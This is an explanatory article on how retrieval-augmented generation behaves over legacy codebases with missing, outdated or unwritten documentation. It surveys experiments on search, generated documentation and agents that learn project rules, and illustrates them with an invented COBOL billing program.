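# Retrieval-augmented generation over incomplete documentation and legacy code: how it fails and how its feasibility is tested

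## How retrieval-augmented generation works on an old codebase

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to make a language model answer from a particular collection of texts. A program searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the model's prompt, so they are available to the model when it writes its answer. The text in the prompt is called the model's context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained a search component and a text generator together to answer questions from them. Many later systems skip the joint training and connect an existing search index to an existing model.

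A legacy codebase is old software, still in use, whose authors, tests or documentation are partly gone. Such code is common. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. The two Treasury systems on the list ran on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. Federal agencies typically spend about 80 per cent of their IT money on operating and maintaining existing systems, including newer ones.

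Anyone who has to change such a system must first find out what it does, and companies hope that a model can shorten this work. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, which rates techniques, moved the use of generative AI to understand legacy code from "Assess" in April 2024 to "Adopt" in November 2025 (*Using GenAI to understand legacy codebases*, 2024). The rating is based on its experience with clients, without published measurements, and also covers AI tools other than RAG. Thoughtworks especially recommended the technique for codebases with "poor, out-of-date or misleading documentation", but a RAG system may draw its answers from that same documentation.

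In an invented example, a company runs a COBOL program called NIGHTBILL every night to calculate late fees. The program skips any account with status code 7. Only the operations manual explained why, and the company has lost it. The layout of an account record (which characters hold the balance, which hold the fee) is defined in a separate shared file, ACCTREC, which NIGHTBILL includes with a single COPY line. The 2011 user guide gives the limit on late fees as $50, but a programmer raised it to $75 in the code in 2019 and didn't update the guide. The night-shift operators all know never to rerun NIGHTBILL on the last night of a quarter, because a rerun would bill some customers twice, but nobody has written this down.

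### From files to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr, 2026) describes, from end to end, a pipeline that answers questions about IPPL, a C++ library for particle simulations. The pipeline uses small models that can run on a laboratory's own machines.

The pipeline begins by splitting files into chunks, the pieces that it will index and retrieve as units. A parser picks out each function and class and stores it with its file path, its name, its parameters and the comment above it. Documentation goes in section by section, and an overlong section becomes several numbered chunks. For NIGHTBILL the natural unit would be the COBOL paragraph, a named block of statements. A cruder method, the sliding window, cuts every file into overlapping stretches of fixed length. It needs no parser, but it can split a function in the middle,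 as Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*

To index the chunks, a language model first writes a short explanation of each one. An embedding model then converts the explanation, code and labels together into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Some questions, such as which files make up a module, match no single function, so the pipeline also summarizes whole files, folders, and functions together with the functions they call. For IPPL, this produced 8,013 records in total. Indexing needs the most computation, and Nobile and colleagues ran it on a data-centre GPU. The pipeline can reuse the index for every later question until the code changes and someone has to rebuild it.

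To turn a question into a query, the pipeline first reformats it to resemble an indexed chunk, with a line for any file name it mentions and a line for the kind of code it concerns. It then embeds the result with the same embedding model it used for the chunks. The model that writes the answer still receives the original question.

Ranking is more intricate. The search returns the nearest records, from a pool of 20 by default, and the pipeline adds files and functions whose exact names occur in the question. It then scores each candidate:

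score = 1 / (1 + d) + 0.4 × (match of names and paths) + 0.7 × (match of kind)

Here d is the distance between the embeddings of the question and the chunk, and "kind" means whether the chunk is the sort of thing the question is about, such as a file or a function. The settings treat a score below 1.25 as very weak. Since the first term cannot exceed 1, even a chunk very close in meaning to the question needs some match of name or kind to reach 1.25. This is a sensible guard against noise in a library with clear names, but in NIGHTBILL it would tend to work against ACCTREC, whose name has nothing to do with billing or fees.

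After scoring, the pipeline keeps at most two chunks from any one file, not counting whole-file summaries. It drops test code unless the question mentions tests, and adds a few related chunks by following links it recorded during indexing between functions, files and folders. The selected chunks go into the prompt, each under its path and name, with an instruction to answer only from this material. If the parser or the search has missed a function, the model cannot reason about it. Nobile and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system.

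Seven small models were tested on 100 questions about IPPL. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and the best model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, got 70 right, 19 partly right and 11 wrong. But GPT-5.4 had written the questions after receiving the complete codebase, so the codebase presumably contained nearly all the answers, which a team with an old system cannot count on.

Retrieval improves code completion considerably, at least for small models. Wu and colleagues tested four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between November 2023 and February 2026, on completing lines of Python. Without retrieved code, 43.8 per cent of the completions matched the original exactly. With it, under the best of four ways of splitting files, 56.9 per cent did. On a second test, in which the completions depend on code in other files, retrieval raised the share of exact matches from 9.1 to 28.4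 per cent for two models from 2023 and 2024.

### Semantic search, keyword search and agent search

Semantic search compares embeddings. A common measure of their closeness is cosine similarity, q·c / (|q||c|), where q and c are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. It reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. Semantic search can match a question to a chunk that shares no words with it. In May 2026, the documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, gave the example of the question "where do we handle authentication?" leading to a file called `middleware/session.ts` in which the word "authentication" never appears. Exact symbols are more likely to cause trouble. Passages about status code 7 and status code 8 mean nearly the same thing in general terms, so their embeddings may well be close together.

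Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long chunks. A search for "ACCTREC" would find that name, but a search for "late fee" would find nothing in a program whose author had called the field LT-CHG. Programmers also use plain text search, especially grep, a tool from 1973 whose history Marti sketches in *Fast regex search*. Grep returns every line that matches a pattern, without ranking them by relevance.

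In agent search, the model searches the codebase itself over several rounds. It lists folders, runs searches, opens files, and chooses each next step based on what it has found. *How Copilot understands your workspace*, Visual Studio Code's documentation for the Copilot coding assistant, gives the example of a request to add error handling to a payment service. The agent might search for payment code by meaning, grep for existing error handling, trace which functions call the payment code, and locate its configuration and tests before reading and editing the files. On NIGHTBILL, an agent could find the COPY line and then open ACCTREC, which a single search cannot do. In *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026), Anthropic, which sells the agent, says that it works on the live files, so there is no index to go out of date. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent needs enough context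 at the start to know where to look. The Copilot documentation warns that the process is not guaranteed to find every relevant file.

Anthropic uses the term RAG only for systems with an embedding index. In the wider sense, an agent does RAG too, since it fetches passages and puts them in the context before answering. Many products combine the methods, and suppliers disagree about how much to rely on each. Cursor's staff wrote in 2026, in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that they were phasing out the semantic index in favour of grep. GitHub still maintains a semantic index for Copilot.

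### Recall@k and pass rate

Testers often evaluate these systems by recall@k and pass rate. Recall@k is the share of the needed items that appear among the first k search results. Pass rate is the share of tasks whose final result is correct according to the testers' chosen check.

Suppose someone asks for the largest late fee NIGHTBILL can charge and how the account record stores the amount. A correct answer depends on three chunks: the paragraph that computes the fee, the line that sets the limit, and the record layout in ACCTREC. The first five results contain the fee paragraph, the limit, a page of the 2011 guide and two chunks from an unrelated report program. Two of the three necessary chunks are there, so recall@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the ACCTREC layout is the eighth result, recall@8 is 1. If the team asks 20 questions and 13 answers are correct, the pass rate is 13/20, or 65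 per cent.

The two numbers can come apart badly. If every one of the 20 questions depended on three chunks and every search missed one, average recall would still be 0.67, while the pass rate might be zero. Recall also counts only items that are in the collection. No file contains the reason for status code 7, so a search on that question can return every relevant chunk there is, score a perfect recall, and leave the model without the answer. (Other retrieval measures also take account of the order of the results.)

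### Four conditions behind a wrong answer

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of how RAG systems fail. They based the list on three of their own systems, for research papers, a university course and biomedical questions, and concluded that a team can validate a RAG system only once it is in operation. The seven points include answers that are absent from the documents, documents that rank too low, and answers that the model fails to extract from its context. A list for old software also needs a separate entry for outdated information, which this one lacks.

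On a legacy codebase, four conditions can each lead to a fluent but wrong answer. They can look the same to the person asking, but they need different fixes.

Sometimes the information is in the index but the search does not return it. For example, ACCTREC, in eighth place, is left out when the prompt has room for only five chunks. Faruk and Abdullah (2026), in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, report a real case from adding RAG to a small web application. One of their 40 test documents was in the index but ranked 12th of 43, outside the ten results that counted. IPPL's index is much larger, and each chunk in it is ranked against 8,012 others. Better search or a longer list of results can fix this kind of failure.

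Better search does not fix outdated information and may make the problem worse. The guide's page on late fees matches a question about the fee limit very well, quite possibly better than the code does, but its $50 figure is out of date. Lewis and colleagues showed in 2020 how closely answers follow the index by asking their system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia. It named 68 per cent of the 2018 office-holders correctly with the 2018 copy, but only 4 per cent with the 2016 copy. Readers may be unable to tell that an answer is outdated. In *Onboarding to a 'legacy' codebase with the help of AI* (2024), a Thoughtworks technologist asked a RAG system over a project wiki how to run an old hospital application, and could not tell whether the steps came from the current instructions or from abandoned pages.

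Some information was never written down, such as the night shift's rule about the end of the quarter. The only written explanation of status code 7 is gone, so its meaning is now missing from the files too. No change to the search can recover either, and the model's general knowledge helps only with public information. In the hospital trial, ChatGPT could explain FHIR, a common standard for health data, without retrieval, but it failed on "HI type", a term specific to that project. A company's private status codes are like "HI type". Barnett and colleagues warn that a system may answer anyway when a question is close to the subject of the documents. A model could easily propose that code 7 marks closed accounts, and nothing in NIGHTBILL's files would contradict it. The missing information has to come from the people who know it, if they are still there.

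Last, the model can misread the correct passage when it is in the context. Suppose ACCTREC defines the fee field as `PIC 9(5)V99`. In COBOL the V marks a decimal point that the record does not store, so the digits 0006250 mean $62.50, but a model that overlooks the V could read them as $6,250. A stronger model is the obvious remedy. Faruk and Abdullah put 12 questions to four models and retrieved the right article every time. The very small flan-t5-small still got three wrong, twice by copying from a different article and once by replying that the question was unanswerable. The other three, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B, made no mistakes. However, each answer depended on a single fact in a short article, which is much easier to read than a record layout that another file includes through a COPY line.

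## Missing documentation

When a page of documentation is missing, the code it described usually still exists, and a model may be able to work without the page. How well it does so depends on what the page contained. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting or falsifying parts of complete documentation and counting how many programming tasks the models could still solve.

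Chen and colleagues used four of the less common Python libraries (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy), with 1,017 suitable functions between them. Fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import each library, compared with more than five million for Pandas, so the models had probably learned less about them in training. Each function had one document with a description, a list of parameters and a code example. In each task, the model received a few lines of code with a function call missing, along with the expected output, and had to supply the call. The model passed if the completed code produced the expected output when run.

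Four models from 2024 attempted the tasks: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They worked with no documentation, with the five documents that keyword search ranked highest, and with the right document supplied by hand, a condition known as oracle retrieval.

Keyword search raised the four models' average pass rate by 83 to 220 per cent, depending on the library. The biggest gain was on Polars, from 18 to 59 per cent. Better search would have helped further. On Ibis, the average was 19 per cent without documentation, 57 per cent with keyword search and 74 per cent with oracle retrieval. Retrieval also did a little harm, as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed about 4 per cent of the tasks with retrieved documents after solving them without any.

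### What deletion does to the search and to the answer

Deleting the code examples did by far the most damage. These are the pass rates of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the four models, across the four libraries:

| Documentation | Five retrieved documents | Right document supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66–82% | 79–90% |
| Without code examples | 22–39% | 56–84% |

The right-hand column shows how much removing the examples hurt generation alone, because the model had the right document every time. Generation did suffer, but the drop is much smaller than in the middle column, so most of the loss came from the search. The recall figures support this. With the examples in place, keyword search put the right document among the first five for 72 to 94 per cent of tasks. Without them, neither keyword search nor the two semantic search methods tested did so for more than 33 per cent.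 The queries consisted largely of code, and a document without an example has little code to match.

Deleting the descriptions had a much smaller effect, ranging from a 10 per cent fall in a model's average pass rate to a 3 per cent rise. Deleting the parameter lists made no difference or helped slightly.

The results for falsified documents were less consistent. An invented extra parameter lowered pass rates by 2 to 6 per cent, and renaming all the parameters lowered them by 5 to 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues also added a false prefix, `func_`, to the function's name. In the description and parameter list, this lowered pass rates by 3 to 8 per cent. In the code example, it lowered them by 37 per cent for both GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen model, but by only 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The first two models seem to have relied more on the code than on the text. However, this pattern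 did not appear when the false name was a synonym of the real one.

### An example that contained the answer

The main experiment has a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues made each task by copying the example from the function's document and removing the line that called the function. They left the complete example in the document, so a successful search put the missing line into the model's context. They did this on purpose, to find the upper limit of what retrieval could achieve, but it means that deleting the example also deleted the answer. The search was also unusually easy, because the query repeated lines of the document word for word. A programmer changing an old system will seldom find the exact line they need in the manual.

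A follow-up removed this advantage. For 133 Ivy functions there was more than one example, so the document could contain one while the task used another with a different result. With the right document supplied, the models solved this many of the 133 tasks:

| Model | No document | Full document, mismatched example | Example deleted | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74 | 111 | 112 | 103 |
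| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 105 | 110 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 54 | 92 | 106 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59 | 88 | 104 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77 | 113 | 111 | 99 |

Four of the five models did better once the mismatched example was removed, although for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the difference was a single task. The models had been copying details that didn't fit. For example, one task needed the setting "SAME", but the example in the document had "VALID", and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote "VALID". It got the call right after the experimenters added four more examples, two with each setting. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a reasoning model, and in its written reasoning it adapted the example to the task.

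Every model also did better with the description and parameter list alone than with the example alone, the reverse of what the main experiment suggested. Ivy makes this result more likely because its functions mirror those of well-known machine-learning libraries, so a model can guess a lot from a description. Even so, the finding that examples matter most seems specific to examples that nearly match the task.

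The form of the question also matters. In a further test on Polars, the models received requests in plain English instead of unfinished code. Deleting the descriptions now halved recall@5, from 31 to 15 per cent, and lowered the average pass rate from 43 to 33 per cent. Deleting the examples left recall about the same but lowered the pass rate to 28 per cent. So the descriptions helped the search find the right function, and the examples helped the model call it. GPT-4o had written each request by summarizing the example with the whole document in view, so the requests may share more wording with the descriptions than a real person's would. Someone who asks NIGHTBILL's index about late fees also uses plain English, and a program with no comments contains very little for such a question to match.

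### Incomplete comments in the code

Documentation includes docstrings as well as library manuals. A docstring is a short text inside Python code that describes a function or a class (a group of functions that work on the same data). Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, measured what happens when docstrings are missing. Their test set, RealClassEval, contains 400 classes from open-source projects. Half come from projects begun after March 2025, too late for the tested models to have trained on them. The model received only the outline of a class, with the names and parameters of its functions, and had to write the rest. An automatic tool generated the tests.

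Seven models released between September 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5, passed 25 to 34 per cent of the tests on these real classes, compared with 84 to 89 per cent on an older set of invented classes. Pass rates were only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher with complete docstrings than with none, and no model's gain was statistically significant.

Documentation may still be useful. The models saw nothing of the project around each class, and their most common error by far was trying to use an attribute or method that an object did not have. Docstrings seldom list what the objects in other files contain, so the missing context for many of these classes was probably in the rest of the code. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the difficulty of writing a class from the lack of project context.

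They then added retrieval for the 200 newer classes. A semantic search found the two most similar classes among the 200 older ones, and the prompt included their complete code. With complete docstrings, retrieval raised pass rates by an average of 1.6 points, and none of the seven gains was significant. With partial docstrings, which kept about 60 per cent of the text, the average gain was 4.3 points. Five models gained significantly, by roughly 4 to 7 points each, but GPT-5 did slightly worse with retrieval. With no docstrings, the average gain was 3.6 points, and no model's result was significant.

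Rahman and colleagues suggest that partial documentation is a "sweet spot" because it gives the model enough information to make sense of the retrieved code, but not enough to do without it. The evidence is thin. The average gains with partial and with missing docstrings differ by less than a point, and Qwen 2.5 Coder gained more with no docstrings (5.9 points) than with partial ones (5.2). The researchers also note that the test without docstrings had too few classes to detect effects of this size reliably. It seems safer to conclude that retrieval helped most of these models a little when documentation was incomplete, and that these figures can't establish whether it stops helping when there is no documentation.

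The retrieved code also came from other projects. It could show how programmers usually write a class of that kind, but not which objects and rules this project uses. Sometimes it misled the models. In the three models whose errors changed significantly, retrieval increased failed imports (attempts to load code that isn't available) from 2 to 7, though it reduced the most common error from 639 cases to 579. A team with a legacy codebase would normally retrieve from that codebase. That should be more useful, but this experiment did not test it. Rahman and colleagues also excluded projects with incomplete documentation and then deleted docstrings at random, whereas the gaps in an old system's documentation may well be concentrated in its strangest code.

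### Having a model write the missing documentation

If the documentation is missing but the code is available, a model can read the code and write new documentation for the index. Researchers at MITRE tested this in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) on MUMPS, the language of a large health-records system, and on assembly code for IBM mainframes. They replaced the programmers' comments with numbered placeholders, asked four models to fill them in, and had specialists rate the results.

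The models wrote good comments for MUMPS code, with GPT-4 Turbo averaging 9.1 out of 10 for factual accuracy. Llama 3 was the most accurate model on assembly code but averaged only 6.5, compared with 7.3 for the original programmers' comments. The assembly ratings are less reliable because the specialists disagreed badly about them. Stronger models have long since replaced all four models tested, so the scores are now of historical interest.

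A more elaborate method, for COBOL, comes from Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*. It works from the bottom up:

1. IBM's Granite-34B, a model trained on code, explains each paragraph in about 75 words. Its prompt includes the names of the variables and of any other paragraphs that this one calls.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the explanation of each calling paragraph, adding what the called paragraphs do. It starts with paragraphs that call nothing and works upwards.
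3. Granite explains a short file directly from its code. If a file exceeds Granite's limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), GPT-4o-mini merges the explanations of its paragraphs instead.
4. GPT-4o-mini merges the file explanations into one for the whole project, using a record of which files call which.

For a long program, the last two stages therefore receive only what a model wrote about the code. Current models can process much longer files, so the cut-off would now be far higher, but a system with millions of lines would still need some merging of this kind.

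### Scoring generated documentation

Lei and colleagues tested their explanations in three ways. They compared them with the original programmers' comments, and on a measure of embedding similarity their method scored 0.407, against 0.405 for Granite working from the code alone. GPT-4o rated the paragraph explanations 6.0 out of 10, against 5.6 for the simpler method. Two of the researchers also checked 54 explanations by hand and found that they covered, on average, 77 per cent of what the comments said and contained almost nothing false.

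That last result is encouraging, but it came from 243 paragraphs, out of 2,316 in the 14 projects, whose comments both researchers had judged to be accurate. Code with accurate comments is probably clearer than the code that needs new documentation.

Similarity to old comments is a poor measure of usefulness. The MITRE team compared a range of automatic scores with the specialists' ratings, and the best, embedding similarity, had a correlation of only 0.34 with usefulness. Measuring similarity also requires an existing comment for comparison, which an undocumented program doesn't have.

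Model judges avoid that problem but have others. In *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) derived criteria from published documentation standards and gave them to GPT-5-mini both for writing documentation and for grading it. Their documentation averaged 3.72 out of 5 under one set of standards, compared with 3.18 for an earlier tool, RepoAgent. Han and colleagues recognise that a system given the grading criteria should score well on them. Three graduate students who didn't know which tool had written which documentation also preferred the new documentation, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.72. The judge also gave lower scores when the experimenters blanked out parts of good documentation, which shows that it can detect missing text but not that it can detect false statements. Its instructions were to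 consider only the document and the criterion, so it could easily miss a false statement in good prose.

Another approach is to test whether the documentation helps anyone answer questions. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWD-Bench, a test built from 4,170 past changes to 12 popular Python projects. Each change provides three tasks: saying whether the project has a certain feature, naming the files that implement it, and filling in missing technical details in a description of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted a sample of 480, using passages retrieved from one of six sources of documentation. The table gives average scores for some of these sources. Guessing would score 50 on the first task, and the score for naming files penalizes both wrong and missed files.

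| Retrieved material | Feature present? | Right files | Exact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 30.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepWiki (generated, by module) | 54.1 | 47.8 | 24.4 |
| Programmers' own documentation | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.2 |
| RepoAgent (generated, by function and class) | 64.9 | 68.3 | 28.1 |
| RepoAgent and source code | 71.6 | 76.8 | 28.8 |

Generated documentation was clearly better than none. RepoAgent's was better than the programmers' own, but DeepWiki's broad summaries were worse than the programmers' documentation on every task. RepoAgent may have had an advantage because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both its documentation and the descriptions in the questions, and text by the same model may match more easily. Someone changing a program often needs the details, but the models struggled with these whichever source they used, and got fewer than a third exactly right even when they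 also had the source code.

The last row is the most useful one for an old codebase. The models did better even though source code took up half of the prompt and left less room for documentation. Wang and colleagues did not test source code alone, so the table doesn't show how much the generated documentation added. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to measuring this, an agent that searched only the code solved 25 of 57 real problem reports. With RepoAgent's documentation it solved 30, which is promising but a difference of only five problems.

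Wang and colleagues also give an example of how far a model judge can go wrong. For a question about the Python tool pylint, a judge scored two pieces of generated documentation 5 out of 5, but the answering model filled in all four missing details with one and none with the other.

### How a wrong explanation becomes a retrieved fact

Readers can check a generated explanation against the code if they doubt it, but they are less likely to do so once it is in an index. Suppose a model documenting NIGHTBILL guesses what status code 7 means and writes that the program "skips closed accounts". The next model merges this into a summary of the file without checking it. Later, someone asks whether closed accounts pay late fees. The code contains only the number, so the generated sentence matches the question far better and ranks first, and the usual measures score the search as perfect. The answering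 model receives the sentence labelled as NIGHTBILL, with an instruction to answer only from the material provided, and replies that closed accounts pay nothing.

Lei and colleagues warn that errors in their paragraph explanations would spread to the file and project levels in this way. None of the experiments above traced a planted false explanation through to an answer, so they don't show how often this happens, but there is evidence for the separate steps. *Context-as-AI-Service* (2026) describes generated documentation that seems plausible when read beside its own file but is wrong because of code in another. Han and colleagues found a likely cause. The tool their system used to identify which functions call each other missed between 24 and 33 per cent of the real connections in the three projects they checked. Documentation for functions with a missed connection scored 3.51 out of 5,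 compared with 3.82 where the tool found them all. The false prefix in Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that some models will copy an error from a retrieved document into their own work.

Retrieving the code together with its explanation can help the answering model detect conflicts between them. This would catch a generated claim that NIGHTBILL charges accounts with code 7, because the code plainly skips them, but not the claim that these accounts are closed. Lei and colleagues found a similar gap in the code of zECS, one of their COBOL projects. Its README, the introductory file by its programmers, describes it as a caching service, which stores data temporarily for other programs. The generated explanation covered the web requests that every file handles, but not their purpose. That omission was harmless, but a wrong guess at the purpose could do harm. A team that indexes generated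 explanations should therefore at least label them as generated and have someone who knows the system check any that state a reason or a business meaning.

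## Unwritten knowledge

Unwritten knowledge means the rules and conventions that a correct answer needs but that no document or comment states. Search cannot retrieve it, and even a prompt containing every company file would lack it. One example is the night shift's rule about rerunning NIGHTBILL.

The label covers two different things. In a keynote for software engineering researchers, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often can't put into words. Status code 7 involves both. Anyone who reads or runs NIGHTBILL can find out that it skips these accounts, but not why. Most experiments on unwritten knowledge concern behaviour that someone could work out from the code, although researchers sometimes describe this knowledge as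 existing only in people's heads.

### When the agent already has the right code

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a coding agent would perform with perfect retrieval. The agent was OpenHands, which is open source and can search, edit and run code, using DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025. The 131 tasks came from *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by some of the same researchers. Each task asks for one function in a project built on a recent AI framework, and a solution counts only if it passes all the unit tests. In the benchmark's own tests, published in January 2026, the best agent was Claude Code, which scored 34.2 per cent.

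With access to the whole repository, the DeepSeek agent solved 25 functions, or 19.1 per cent of the tasks. The experimenters then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, and it solved only five more. This raised the pass rate to about 23 per cent, a relative gain of 19.9 per cent. Finally, they had the agent explore the repository, summarize what it learned about those dependencies, and work with the summaries as well. This produced a relative gain of 4.8 per cent, or about one function.

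In one failure, the agent had to write a function that sets up a RAG engine (some of the benchmark's projects are themselves RAG systems). Its code ran without errors but passed none of the tests, because it broke two conventions that other parts of the project depend on.

The first agreement was about embeddings. Elsewhere, the project wraps each user's question in a template before embedding it, so the new function had to wrap the chunks in the same template to keep the embeddings comparable. The agent embedded the bare chunks, which would have made the search worse without causing an error. The second agreement was about the choice of model. Two later stages, one that splits up questions and one that writes answers, look up their model in a shared register. The function had to enter the model there, but the agent passed it only to the engine, so the later stages would have silently used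 a default model.

Jiang and colleagues say that no place in the codebase states the first agreement. No sentence states it, but the project does contain the code on the other side of each agreement. The experimenters supplied the code that the function uses. They probably left out the code that wraps the questions and the stages that look up the model, because the function never calls them. The agent could have opened those files, but it never looked for either agreement, and its log shows no sign that it suspected a gap. The direct dependencies were therefore not enough context, even though a recall score based on them would have been perfect. The choice of agent also mattered more than the extra code. SWE-Agent, another open-source agent, solved 34 of the tasks with the same model and no special help.

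Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, found a similar limit with documentation. They chose two public Python libraries from 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for a company's private code, and gave three models the correct documentation for every function a task required. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, oracle retrieval | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, oracle retrieval |
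|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

The documentation helped a lot with ndonnx, but no model reached 60 per cent on either library. Li and colleagues conclude that the documentation shows models which functions to use but not how to use them. Their examples of errors are more varied than this conclusion suggests. In one, the model called Python's `len()` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support it, and the documentation in the prompt didn't mention this. In another, it combined two functions whose results had incompatible shapes. In a third, it used a sum where the task called for a mean, an error that is unrelated to unwritten knowledge and that a stronger model would be less likely to make. Li and colleagues don't count the errors of each type, and all three models are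 now old, so the share caused by gaps in the documentation is unknown.

### Learning rules by running the code

PRAXIS, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, makes the agent practise on a codebase before it does any real work there. The system picks functions that contain business rules, that many other functions call, or that call many others. A model reads each function, describes what it does, and writes test inputs that must execute more than 80 per cent of its lines. The system then deletes the function's body, and the agent rewrites it from the description. The system runs both versions on the same inputs (differential testing) and shows the agent every case in which the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to remove the differences. If it fails, the system shows it the original code.

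On NIGHTBILL, the agent might write a routine that charges every overdue account. For an account with status code 7, the new routine would return a fee where the original returns none, exposing the rule.

The agent records each discovery as a note with four parts: when the rule applies, what it is, the evidence for it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system attaches the note to the function in a map of the codebase, which links functions that call each other or share data, and copies it to linked functions if a model considers it relevant to them. When several notes express the same rule, the system merges them and combines their confidences c₁, c₂ and so on:

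merged confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

Two notes with a confidence of 0.5 each would merge into one with 0.75, above the 0.7 a note needs before the agent can see it. The formula treats the notes as independent evidence, but the same model wrote them all and could easily make the same mistake twice.

During real work, whenever the agent searches for, opens or edits a function, the system adds the relevant notes to the result. The agent therefore receives a rule even if it had no reason to look for one.

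To find out which parts of the method matter, Jiang and colleagues replaced or removed them one at a time. All the results in this table are for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Method | Functions solved, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 25 (19.1%) |
| OpenCollab, the best competing method | 36 (27.5%) |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS | 42 (32.1%) |
| PRAXIS, rules taken directly from the source code without practice | 36 (27.5%) |
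| PRAXIS, notes as plain text without the four parts | 38 (29.0%) |
| PRAXIS, no map of the codebase | 37 (28.2%) |
| PRAXIS, semantic search for notes instead of automatic delivery | 37 (28.2%) |

Practice made the biggest difference, although the four reduced versions are only one or two functions apart. The version that only read the code solved 11 more functions than OpenHands alone, and practice added another six. Reading therefore seems to have supplied about two-thirds of the gain, once the system delivered what it had found at the right moment. Jiang and colleagues take the result as confirmation that direct analysis of the source code cannot recover tacit knowledge, but these figures suggest that it can recover some.

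The benefit varied greatly between models. PRAXIS raised the number of functions solved from 21 to 56 with GPT-5.5 (April 2026), but only from 34 to 36 with Qwen3.6-Plus. On a separate set of bugs in scientific software, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 27.2 to 31.2 per cent.

An agent would find it harder to practise on an old system. The benchmark uses thoroughly documented frameworks created since March 2024, and its functions can run separately in a prepared environment. A paragraph of NIGHTBILL shares its data with the rest of the program, so testing it alone would take a lot of preparation. Differential testing also treats the old program's behaviour as correct, so if NIGHTBILL has rounded some fees wrongly since 1994, the agent will learn the error as a rule.

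Li and colleagues' system, MEMCoder, learns from ordinary tasks instead of practice. After each task, it stores the code that worked or a short note on what went wrong, and adds these to the prompts for similar tasks later. For example, it stored a note that raw inputs must first be converted into ndonnx's own array type. Across five models, two libraries and three methods of retrieving documentation, this raised the pass rate by an average of 18.4 percentage points. However, the system could check its code against an average of more than nine unit tests per task, and legacy codebases often lack such tests.

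### Explicit and implicit rules

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) describes a test on a system that runs the business side of shopping malls. The system has been in use for over 20 years and is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. In April 2026, the researchers had Claude Code, with the model Opus 4.6, translate 12 of the system's features into C#. For each feature, the agent had the original source code and one attempt, without human feedback.

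Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 things that the new version had to reproduce. They comprised 160 rules, such as checks and calculations, and 171 database operations. The agent reproduced 70 per cent of them overall, with 92 per cent for simple features, 81 per cent for those of medium complexity and 47 per cent for the two most complex features. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions and six were incorrect implementations. An omission is easy to overlook because the new program can run well without the missing rule.

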